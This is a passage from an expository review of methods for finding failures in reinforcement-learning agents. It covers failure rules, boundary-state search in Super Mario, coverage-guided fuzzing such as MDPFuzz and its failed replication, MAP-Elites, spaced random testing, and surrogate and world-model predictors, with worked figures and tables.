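Thousands of failed episodes are too many to read, so Zolfagharian and colleagues use them to train *decision trees*. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about whether an episode contains a certain abstract state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as this one for CartPole:

If an episode visits S12 and S23 but not S5, it fails.

To interpret the labels, the researchers took the median position, speed and angle of the real states in each group. In S12 and S23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans far to the right. The agent can catch the pole only by driving the cart further right, which takes the cart over the border. In S5, the cart is also right of centre, but it still has room to move and the pole leans less. From S5, the agent can usually straighten the pole in the remaining space, which explains why these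 failed episodes don't include S5.

The rule makes physical sense, but it describes the end of the faulty episodes. By the time the cart reaches S12, the mistake that sent it towards the border with a leaning pole has probably happened. The rule also doesn't account for the order of the states, so it can't help find the decisive step. An engineer would have to look at the earlier part of these episodes, perhaps starting with how the cart bypassed S5.

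The agent could have avoided this failure by letting the pole drop, since only crossing the border counts as a failure. But it has no reason to do so, because it receives a point for every step and no penalty for crossing the border. The failure therefore comes partly from the reward, and Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that their standard reward functions do little to prevent such failures.

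In CartPole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75%, so nearly all the episodes they flagged had failed, and they caught 98.9% of the failures. For Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25% and 93%. These figures are probably too high, because all the failed episodes in the data came from STARLA and all the successful ones from ordinary runs, so a tree could score well partly by recognising spliced episodes. Episodes with shared stretches could also end up in both the training data and the test data.

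Half of the episodes in the data were failures, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in use. The CartPole figures imply that the rules wrongly flag about 1.25% of successful episodes. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes, that would mean more than 120 false alarms for every real failure. The rules may still help an engineer understand the failures, but they would be a poor way to detect them in an agent that rarely fails.

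### Backtracking to the edge of failure

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario has to reach the end of a level without falling into a pit or running into an enemy. Before testing the agents, they solve the level with a *depth-first search*, which works as follows:

1. Take one action after another until Mario finishes the level or dies.
2. After a death, go back one step and try a different action.
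3. If every action from a state leads to death, mark the state as a dead end and go back another step.

Suppose Mario runs into a pit. The search backtracks through the fall one step at a time, trying other actions, but none of them helps in mid-air. At the last step on solid ground, a jump carries Mario across, and the search continues from there. Once Mario finishes the level, the program deletes the dead ends, which leaves one successful path, the *reference trace*.

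The last step before the pit is a *boundary state*. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy is certain to fail from it. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action can lead from it to a bad state. That action would be the first fatal step in Ishmam and Marino's sense. The search finds boundary states without extra work, because they are the points on the reference trace where it had to backtrack from a dead end.

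If the environment is random, the search repeats each action until it has probably seen even the rarest outcome. The number of repeats comes from the same formula as for finding a rare failure by random testing. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, the search must try every action 22 times in each state it visits to have a 90% chance of seeing that outcome.

The main requirement is a simulator that can be reset to any earlier state. The program can load a saved state or replay the same actions from the start, but replaying is reliable only if the simulator responds the same way each time. Neither method is possible with a physical robot or a car on a real street.

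The search must also be able to solve the task, which Mazouni and colleagues see as the method's key limitation. This is harder when a fatal mistake takes longer to cause a visible failure. A fall into a pit takes only a few steps, but if a car crash becomes unavoidable 20 steps before it happens, the search may have to try a huge number of action sequences before it backtracks past the mistake. Merging similar states can reduce this number.

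The reference trace passes through each of its boundary states and still reaches the goal, so failures from those states are avoidable, at least if the game responds the same way each time. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) keeps a test only if at least one of several policies passes it, so failures on its tests are avoidable too.

The dead ends are less certain because the search in the Mario experiments used only two moves, running fast to the right and jumping to the right. An agent that can also slow down or turn back might escape from a state that the search marked as a dead end.

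### What happened at the boundary states

To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues replay the reference trace up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. If Mario dies within those steps, the agent fails the test. They run each test ten times.

Three agents each trained for 80,000 episodes on the first level, with different sets of moves. The agent with only the two moves that the search used was the safest and failed about 10% of the tests. The agent with the most moves failed about 38%. It had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which agents explore most during training. Starting it a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed failures at two places where starting it exactly at the boundary state had revealed none.

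On the second level, even the safest agent died nearly every time at several boundary states. The search for boundary states took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents had taken days on a computer cluster.

Tappler and colleagues also tested agents trained with less frequent rewards, which they expected to make the penalty for losing a life matter more. After 20,000 episodes, these agents were less safe than those with the normal reward in all but one comparison. However, the agent with the most moves behaved safely at one boundary state where it had been unsafe with the normal reward, an improvement that an average score would have hidden.

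These percentages don't measure how often the agents fail in normal play. An agent that always jumps early never reaches the last step before a pit, so it may fail the test there and still finish the level every time. The search program put the agents in positions and at speeds they might never have reached by themselves, which probably favoured the two-move agent because it plays with the same moves as the search. The researchers also didn't test the agents from random points on the same trace, so it is unclear how much the boundary states improve on randomly chosen ones.

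Another set of tests forced the agent through every combination of actions just before each boundary state. Some combinations may lead straight into a dead end, so failures in these tests aren't always the agent's fault.

### A rule or a list

STARLA's rules and Tappler and colleagues' boundary states suit different jobs. A rule covers many episodes, including some that nobody has run yet. But its abstract states depend on one network's Q-values. Retraining the agent changes those values, so S12 no longer means the same thing and engineers can't simply use the old rule to check the repair.

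Boundary states are a property of the game level, so the same tests work on any agent that plays it. Tappler and colleagues used them to compare agents at four stages of training. Boundary states also matter because one action there can decide the outcome, and the test shows whether the agent chooses correctly. STARLA instead finds failing episodes and states associated with failure, many of which come after the decisive step.

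The list is narrower than the rule because it covers only one route through one level, and a new level needs a new search. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a single successful route may not pass near every danger. They also write that the method works only for agents that choose their actions at random. This seems mistaken, because Tappler and colleagues tested Q-learning agents and define a policy as having one fixed action per state. Pranger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Mario study, later wrote that passing such tests gives no assurance of safety, because the tests lack a proper measure of coverage.

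A boundary can also be specific to the agent rather than the environment. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) searches for pairs of similar states where a driving model succeeds from one and fails from the other. These pairs mark the limit of the model's ability, which may be far from the point where failure becomes unavoidable. Because the two states are so close that chance can change the result, the method re-runs each pair three times during the search and ten times afterwards.

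Whether a short rule can describe an agent's failures depends on how they are distributed. Lin and colleagues plotted the failing configurations of several agents and found that some formed solid blocks, which a short rule can describe, while others were isolated points, which have to be listed individually. They therefore try the hardest starting conditions first, such as a high initial speed in CartPole, and spread the remaining tests evenly. This took less than half the testing effort of random testing.

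An engineer who knows where an agent fails must still work out what it should have done. In *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci use a program that learns rules from the agent's decisions instead of its failures. The rules describe which actions the agent takes and avoids, and the program extends them using knowledge of the task. In CartPole, a rule for a pole that leans left could be extended to a pole that leans right, with the action mirrored. The program then forces the agent to follow the extended rule. If the agent performs better, it had not learned the general rule, and the extended rule is a candidate repair.

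## Fuzzing guided by coverage, and its failed replication

Tappler and colleagues' tests don't show how much of the game remains untested. Software testers face the same problem with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. They usually address it by recording which parts of the code run on each input. If an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Testers hope that inputs that reach new behaviour will also expose more faults.

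To fuzz a trained agent this way, a tester needs a substitute for code. Researchers first tried the network's neurons, and later the states the agent passes through.

### Counting active neurons

Code coverage is of little use for judging tests of a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines of arithmetic. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. A single random input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

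Their tool alters images to activate idle neurons and to make networks trained for the same job disagree. In one example, a driving network correctly turns left at a bend, but turns right into the guardrail when the image is slightly darker. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. Because it optimized for coverage and disagreement together, these errors don't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for errors.

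In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more errors. They took standard methods for making images that fool a network, added a term that spreads activity over more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of images for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They warn against generating tests just to increase neuron coverage, though they don't call it useless.

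Newer criteria also have problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one that measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more, at +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. The criterion's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They recommend comparing coverage criteria on real faults or, if those aren't available, planted ones.

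### How MDPFuzz works

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) measures coverage over the states an agent visits. It rejects neuron coverage partly because that metric assesses each input separately, while an agent responds to a long series of related inputs. Neuron coverage also requires access to the network, which testers of commercial systems may not have.

MDPFuzz counts only serious outcomes such as collisions as faults, because an odd action often does no harm. In 1,000 simulated drives of 100 frames each, a driving agent never crashed when it was forced to steer as far left or right as possible in one random frame. When it was forced to do this in half of the frames, it crashed in only 11.5% of the drives. MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, so it finds starting states that lead to failure, not the steps that decide the outcome.

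The search works as follows:

1. Run the agent from many random starting states. Store each start in a pool, along with its reward, its sensitivity and its density.
2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity, and change it slightly.
3. Run the agent from the changed start. If it crashes, save the start as a failure.
4. If it doesn't crash, add the changed start to the pool if it earned less reward than the original start, or if its density is below a threshold.
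5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the time runs out.

*Sensitivity* estimates how strongly a small change to the start affects the outcome. MDPFuzz nudges the start at random, runs the agent again and calculates:

sensitivity = |reward − reward after the nudge| / size of the nudge

Suppose a nudge of size 0.1 lowers the reward from 80 to 50 for one start and from 80 to 78 for another. Their sensitivities are 300 and 20. If the pool contains only these two, MDPFuzz picks the first with probability 300/320, or 94%.

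*Density* estimates how familiar a run is, given the runs so far. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the formula is:

density = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

Here p(s₀) is high if earlier runs often visited states like s₀, and p(s₀, s₁) is high if they often visited states like s₀ and s₁ in succession. Each ratio therefore estimates how likely one state is to follow another. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. MDPFuzz treats a run with low density as new behaviour because it is unlike earlier runs.

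MDPFuzz computes these numbers with two *Gaussian mixture models*, one for single states and one for pairs. Such a model describes where data points lie by adding up several bell-shaped hills, each with its own centre, width and weight. Pang and colleagues used ten hills per model. When a run has low density, MDPFuzz adjusts the hills to include it. In their example, a run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz adds its start to the pool. The adjustment raises the run's density to 0.048, so MDPFuzz will reject similar runs in future unless they earn less reward.

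The models are faster than measuring the distance between a new run and every earlier one. For a driving agent, measuring those distances took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored runs and 157 seconds with 3,000, while the models took a quarter of a second regardless of the number of earlier runs.

### The original result

Pang and colleagues tested five agents with MDPFuzz for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. Two agents drove cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. Of the other three, one steered aircraft away from collisions, one guided a group of robots to landmarks, and one walked on two legs over obstacles. MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes per agent. About 1 in 20 tests of one CARLA agent ended in a crash, compared with about 1 in 6,600 for the group of robots.

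The researchers tried to make sure that every crash was avoidable. In CARLA, for example, the agent's car starts at rest and the other vehicles don't cause crashes, so a policy that stays put is safe. Further training on the crashes also helped repair the aircraft agent, which crashed 29 times in a new 12-hour search, compared with 139 before.

To test whether coverage helps, Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz again without the density rule, so that a changed start entered the pool only if it earned less reward. They report that this version found far fewer crashes. In the aircraft task, the two versions were close for the first four hours. The version without coverage then ran out of starts that lowered the reward, while full MDPFuzz found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues called the comparison strong evidence that coverage guidance works.

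### Bugs and a missing baseline

Mazouni, Gotlieb, Spieker and Acher checked this result in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024). They repaired and re-ran the original code, then wrote their own version from the published description.

The original code for the group of robots had two serious bugs. It stored a reference to each starting state in the pool instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the robots moved and ended up as the final state, in which they had already failed or finished. The code also nudged each start to measure its sensitivity, but never put the simulator into the nudged state. In the walking task, about 20% of the changes to the start did nothing, because the check that the new start differed from the old one was disabled.

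The main claim depended on a comparison with a version without coverage, but that version was missing for every task except walking. The walking baseline still calculated the densities and then ignored them, which wasted much of its running time. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about this, Pang and colleagues suggested creating the missing baselines by changing the rule for keeping a start. Those baselines would also calculate densities they didn't need. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used such a baseline.

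The code also differed from the published method. It capped each ratio in the density formula at 1 and used only 10% of the states in a run to adjust the model of state pairs. Pang and colleagues described the second change as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, wrote proper baselines and repeated the timed experiments on four tasks. The version without coverage now found more failures in three of them, and full MDPFuzz found more only in CARLA. For the group of robots, they could reproduce the original result only by leaving at least one of the bugs in place, which suggests the bugs were present in the original experiments.

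### Seven tasks with equal numbers of tests

A timed comparison favours the simpler fuzzer, because it can run more tests while MDPFuzz is calculating densities. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore ran 5,000 tests per task with each fuzzer and with random testing, to separate the benefit of coverage from the time spent calculating it. They used their own implementation and added three tasks: CartPole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Taxi (carrying passengers around a grid). They repeated each search five times, or three times in CARLA.

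The fuzzer without coverage found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz in the aircraft task and 33% more in CARLA. In the other five tasks, the two found similar numbers of failures. Coverage guidance also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulator itself is slow.

The size of the two large gaps is less certain than coverage's lack of benefit. In the aircraft task, results without coverage varied widely between repetitions. CARLA has some randomness that testers can't switch off, and there were only three repetitions. The comparison in CARLA also reversed between the original code and the new implementation. Coverage may do harm because starts kept for their novelty use up turns that would otherwise go to starts with low reward, which are closer to failure.

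A poor choice of settings doesn't seem to explain the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three density thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and found none that justified using coverage. The threshold made little difference because most densities were either close to zero or extremely large. These extremes arise because the formula multiplies 99 ratios for a run of 100 states. If every ratio is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if every ratio is 1.1, it is about 12,500. Densities also depend on the units used. Recording one position in centimetres instead of metres would divide the density of the whole run by 100¹⁰⁰ without changing the agent's behaviour. A fixed threshold such as 0.01 therefore has no natural meaning.

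Fuzzing still worked without coverage, and both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did about equally well. The agent there failed from only about 0.5% of starts, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts to check whether the failures were scattered evenly, which would give a fuzzer nothing to follow. They found that the failures were concentrated in certain areas. The fuzzers should have been able to exploit this but didn't, which suggests that fuzzing may not help much in testing agents that rarely fail.

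Mazouni and Gotlieb also plotted the failures from each method and saw no sign that coverage guidance found more varied failures, which could have made it worthwhile even if it found fewer. In four tasks, the three methods found failures in the same areas. In CARLA and the robot task, random testing found the widest range of failures, while those found by both fuzzers were concentrated in particular clusters. The plots are only a rough guide because they reduce up to 406 dimensions to two.

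Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against using MDPFuzz's coverage model and recommend the simpler fuzzer. They add that extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general would require more research. Lin and colleagues later misstated the replication's main result, writing that it had found the coverage strategy effective but slow.

The four researchers who ran the replication also call for a shared framework with standard tasks and measures, to make methods easier to compare. Three of them have since helped write *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for running different kinds of test on the same agent. Gross and colleagues say the field still lacks mature tools that combine the main methods.

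### Filling a grid of behaviours

The same four researchers tried a more direct way of finding varied failures. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), the tester chooses two numbers that describe the agent's behavior in a run. For Lunar Lander, these are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The two numbers define a 50-by-50 grid, so a soft landing on the left and a hard landing on the right belong to different cells.

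A search algorithm called *MAP-Elites* then tries to fill the grid. It picks a start from an occupied cell, changes it slightly, runs the agent and finds the cell that matches the agent's behaviour. The new start goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the new start led to a lower reward than the one already there. The search therefore looks for the worst run for each kind of behaviour, whereas MDPFuzz can fill its pool with many versions of the same bad run.

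The researchers compared MAP-Elites with MDPFuzz and with *Novelty Search*, which looks for unusual behaviour and ignores the reward. Each method had 5,000 tests and ten repetitions. The table shows how each method's number of failures differed from that of random testing. The figures for Lunar Lander and the MAP-Elites figure for Taxi are the largest differences reported.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
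|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | about 0 |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. It did so in Lunar Lander even though neither fuzzer had beaten random testing in the replication's very similar set-up. This is possibly because MAP-Elites stores failing starts in its grid and goes on changing them, while MDPFuzz saves a changed start that fails but doesn't add it to the pool.

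The evidence on how varied the failures are is mixed. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing and filled 189% more cells with them, so the extra failures weren't just repeats. But a method that finds more failures will naturally fill more cells, and Mazouni and colleagues didn't compare equal numbers of failures. In the other two tasks, the methods filled about the same number of cells with failures.

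The grid also favours the method that uses it to search, so Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the final states of the failed runs were. By this measure, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search did up to 30% worse than random testing in Lunar Lander. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but later hit the same edge of the terrain. Whether these count as many failures or one depends on whether the tester is interested in the approach or the crash. In Taxi, the failures that MDPFuzz found ended in states up to 50% further apart than those from random testing.

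The results also depend on which behaviours are measured. With four pairs of measurements for the walking robot, MAP-Elites' advantage over random testing ranged from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

### Spreading the starts evenly

MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites both use the reward to estimate how close a run came to failing. Lin and colleagues' method, *Prior Random Testing* (PRT), doesn't use rewards or any other test results. It chooses each new starting state by its distance from the earlier ones, so a tester could plan all the tests before running any.

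Suppose a start consists of one number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A test at 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. A test at 1 would be 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, so PRT tries 1 next, and then 0.5. The rule favours the ends of the range because a test there has a neighbour on only one side.

When a start consists of several numbers, finding the emptiest point exactly takes too much computation. PRT instead finds the number with the widest gap, chooses a value for it, and keeps only the earlier tests close to that value. It then repeats this for the remaining numbers. It also adds a little randomness, so new tests usually land near the chosen point rather than exactly on it.

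The preference for extreme values helps when extreme starts are the hardest, as in CartPole. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley, near the middle of the range. For such tasks, the tester swaps the middle and the ends, so a test that PRT would have placed at an end goes to the middle instead.

Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four other methods on agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The four were MDPFuzz; MAP-Elites; CureFuzz, which replaces MDPFuzz's density with a curiosity score; and G-Model, which trains an image-style generator to produce starting states. The fourth task, Humanoid, is a walking robot whose starting state is a set of 47 numbers. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 searches.

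| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, the other four methods did worse than random testing. Successful CartPole runs all earn the same reward, so reward can't guide a search towards failures. In Lunar Lander, some safe starts near the centre earn low rewards, which may lead the search away from failures. MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, where starts with low rewards surround the failures.

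However, the figures for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz don't count the runs needed to collect their starting points. Lin and colleagues gave both methods 2,000 random starts from which the agent succeeded. With the runs that produced those starts included, MDPFuzz's 96 tests in Mountain Car become at least 2,096, about the same as random testing. The Mountain Car agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, so a tester collecting the starts would have a 67% chance of finding a failure in the first 2,000 runs, before MDPFuzz began its search.

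Lin and colleagues switched off MDPFuzz's density rule in Humanoid, so its result there doesn't involve coverage. They did this because calculating the density of a single run took about 553 seconds, and preparing the 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days. PRT's lead in this task is less certain, because its differences from CureFuzz and MAP-Elites aren't statistically significant.

The comparison measures only the time to the first failure, whereas most of the competing methods are designed to find as many failures as possible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this puts those methods at a disadvantage. They also had to choose MAP-Elites' settings for three of the tasks by analogy with another task. Finding a first failure quickly is still valuable when an agent rarely fails, because the tester then knows there are failures to look for.

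The researchers also measured how evenly each method spread 10,000 starts. PRT did best, as its design would suggest, and random testing came second. MAP-Elites spread its starts much less evenly, because after finding a failure it mostly tries variations of that start. Its grid encourages variety in the agent's behavior, but that doesn't guarantee varied starts. In CartPole, MAP-Elites missed a group of failures that begin with the cart far to the left and hardly moving.

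PRT depends on the tester knowing which starting states are hard. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues guessed slightly wrong, since the failures were some way to the right of the valley's lowest point. PRT still needed only about a fifth as many tests as random testing. Lin and colleagues didn't try a version that spreads the tests evenly without favouring hard starts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from even spacing and how much from human knowledge of the task.

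## Predicting failures from the agent's training log

Lin and colleagues' method works best when a person already knows which starting conditions are hard. The agent's training log contains some of the same information. An agent may play hundreds of thousands of episodes during training, and the log can record the configuration and result of each. Most of the recorded failures come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, but they may still show where the final version is likely to fail.

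A *surrogate* is a learned model that quickly predicts the result of a test without running it. If a surrogate can learn from the training log which configurations are dangerous, a tester can screen thousands of candidates in seconds and simulate only the ones that look most dangerous.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drives a racing car and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, Humanoid, it controls a human-like body and fails if the body falls. A typical Humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Learning to predict such rare failures from the final agent alone would take more episodes than training the agent did.

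They therefore trained a neural network on the log to predict the probability of failure from the configuration, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise being added to the agent's actions. To choose a test for the final agent, the program draws 1,000 random configurations for the driving task, or 10,000 for Humanoid, and runs only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails.

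A simple model shows why old failures can help:

chance of failure = difficulty of the configuration × weakness of the agent

Suppose configuration A has a difficulty of 0.5 and B has 0.05. An agent with a weakness of 0.2 fails in 10% of episodes from A and 1% from B. In 1,000 episodes from each, it fails about 100 times from A and 10 from B, so the network can learn that A is ten times as dangerous. A much better agent, with a weakness of 0.0002, would probably not fail at all in those episodes. The network may misjudge the final agent's weakness, but that error scales every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of configurations stays the same.

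Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. The method stops working if the final agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't, because the configurations that failed in the log are then the wrong ones to test. Failures from the start of training are also uninformative, since an untrained agent fails wherever it begins, so Uesato and colleagues discarded that part of the log.

The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents.

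| Task | Random tests | Replaying old failures | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For Humanoid, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a failure. The predictor took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train. Replaying the configurations where the agent failed during training is simpler and also beats random testing, but one of the five Humanoid agents had learned to handle all of them. That agent still failed in other configurations, and the predictor found failures in all five agents, needing at most 56 episodes on average. The predictor had therefore generalized beyond the specific configurations that caused failures during training.

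The predictor can also speed up estimates of how often the agent fails. The program tests dangerous configurations more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. It accepts a random configuration with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. A configuration with a predicted rate of 0.04 is accepted 20% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001 is accepted 1% of the time, so a failure from the first counts one-twentieth as much as a failure from the second. On Humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. This also suggests that the predictor didn't assign far too low a failure rate to a large group of failures, because occasional failures from such a group would get huge weights and make the estimates erratic.

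Such estimates help in choosing which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions from one training process and found that reliability didn't rise steadily, so the last version wasn't a safe choice. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing couldn't distinguish between them. Choosing with the predictor gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

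### Changing a configuration to make it worse

Choosing the worst of 10,000 random configurations is a crude search. Indago, presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), starts from one configuration and repeatedly changes it to raise the predicted chance of failure. The prediction comes from a surrogate model, a small neural network trained on configurations and their results.

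They tested it on three tasks. In *Parking*, the agent steers a car into a chosen slot among 20, some of them occupied. The configuration sets the chosen slot, the occupied slots, and the car's starting position and heading. In their version of *Humanoid*, the agent makes a body walk, and the configuration is 47 numbers that set the body's starting pose and speeds. In *DonkeyCar*, the agent drives along a track using camera images, and the configuration sets the track's bends and straights.

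Indago finds the number in the configuration that most affects the surrogate's prediction and changes it in the more dangerous direction. For example, it might turn the car to face away from its slot. One version of the search, hill climbing, makes small changes to a single configuration and keeps the best result. The other is a genetic search like STARLA's, but it recombines configurations instead of episodes. Both can start from configurations where the agent failed during training.

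The surrogate is not very accurate. In Parking, only 24% of the configurations it labelled as failures were failures, and it identified 17% of all failures. Biagiola and Tonella argue that the surrogate only needs to indicate which direction to search in. Each search in the table proposed 100 configurations. The second row uses Uesato and colleagues' method with Indago's surrogate.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
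|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

When the researchers trained the agents further on the failing configurations, the agents learned to pass them, so the failures were avoidable.

The last row weakens the case for Indago, because replaying old failures needs no surrogate or search, yet it found the most failures in Parking and slightly more than hill climbing in DonkeyCar. To test Indago without useful old failures, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks. The Parking and DonkeyCar logs then contained fewer than 20 usable failures each, so they trained a surrogate to predict how close an episode came to failing, measured, for example, by how far the car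 strayed from the centre of the road. Starting from random configurations, Indago found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks, compared with 1, 1 and 2 from replay.

### Imagining the episode

Indago's surrogate uses only the configuration and result of each episode in the log. The log may also contain what the agent observed and did at every step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use these records to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds. To score a configuration, their program, DreamTest, generates imagined episodes from it:

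1. The network turns the configuration into an internal state that stands for the situation at the start.
2. It predicts the agent's next action from that state.
3. It updates the state, using the action and the configuration. The update includes some randomness, so the same configuration can lead to different episodes.
4. It predicts the chance that the episode ends at this step and the chance that such an ending would be a failure.
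5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The network receives the configuration at every step, so that a bend in the road is still there when the imagined car reaches it. DreamTest doesn't query the real agent, because the network has learned to imitate the actions in the log.

Let dₜ be the predicted chance that an episode still running at step t ends there, and yₜ the predicted chance that this ending is a failure. The score of an imagined episode is:

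wₜ = (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

The weight wₜ is the probability that the episode reaches step t and then ends. If the imagined episode stops while it still has some probability of continuing, DreamTest adds that probability to the last step's weight.

Suppose an imagined car passes close to a parked vehicle at step 2 and reaches its slot at step 3.

| Step | Chance of ending, d | Weight, w | Chance of failure, y | w × y |
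|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 |

The 0.09 in the last row is the chance that the episode is still running after step 3. The episode's score is 0.56. Using only the last prediction would give 0.30, which doesn't reflect the likely crash. The highest prediction is 0.90, but using that would leave out the good chance that the car gets past. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes, so if a second one scored 0.20, the configuration would score 0.38.

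### When the labels in the log go stale

Earlier studies judged surrogates by how well they predicted the results in the log. Xu and colleagues point out that these results become outdated, because the final agent may succeed where an earlier version failed, so they re-ran the test configurations with the final agent.

| Task | Configurations re-run | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Failure rate, log | Failure rate, re-run |
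|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The change in the overall failure rate doesn't show how many individual labels were wrong. The 2.6% rate for Parking corresponds to about 118 recorded failures, and 71 of them, or roughly 60%, were no longer failures. The share is about the same for Humanoid and nearly 40% for DonkeyCar. A surrogate that perfectly predicted the log would therefore be wrong about many of the final agent's failures.

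Learning probably explains most of the changes in Parking, where far more labels changed to a pass than to a failure. In Humanoid, the numbers of changes in each direction were nearly equal, as they would be if the researchers had run the same agent twice in a simulator with some randomness. They re-ran each configuration only once, so the figures don't separate learning from chance. Biagiola and Tonella had accounted for chance in their own Humanoid and DonkeyCar tests by running each configuration ten times and counting it as a failure only if the agent failed more than half the time.

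Xu and colleagues used the new labels to compare DreamTest with five surrogates, including Indago's, that take only the configuration as input. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real failures among the top-ranked configurations, averaged as the tester works down the list until every failure is found. A random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

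| Task | Random ranking | Best of the five | DreamTest | DreamTest's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 97% |
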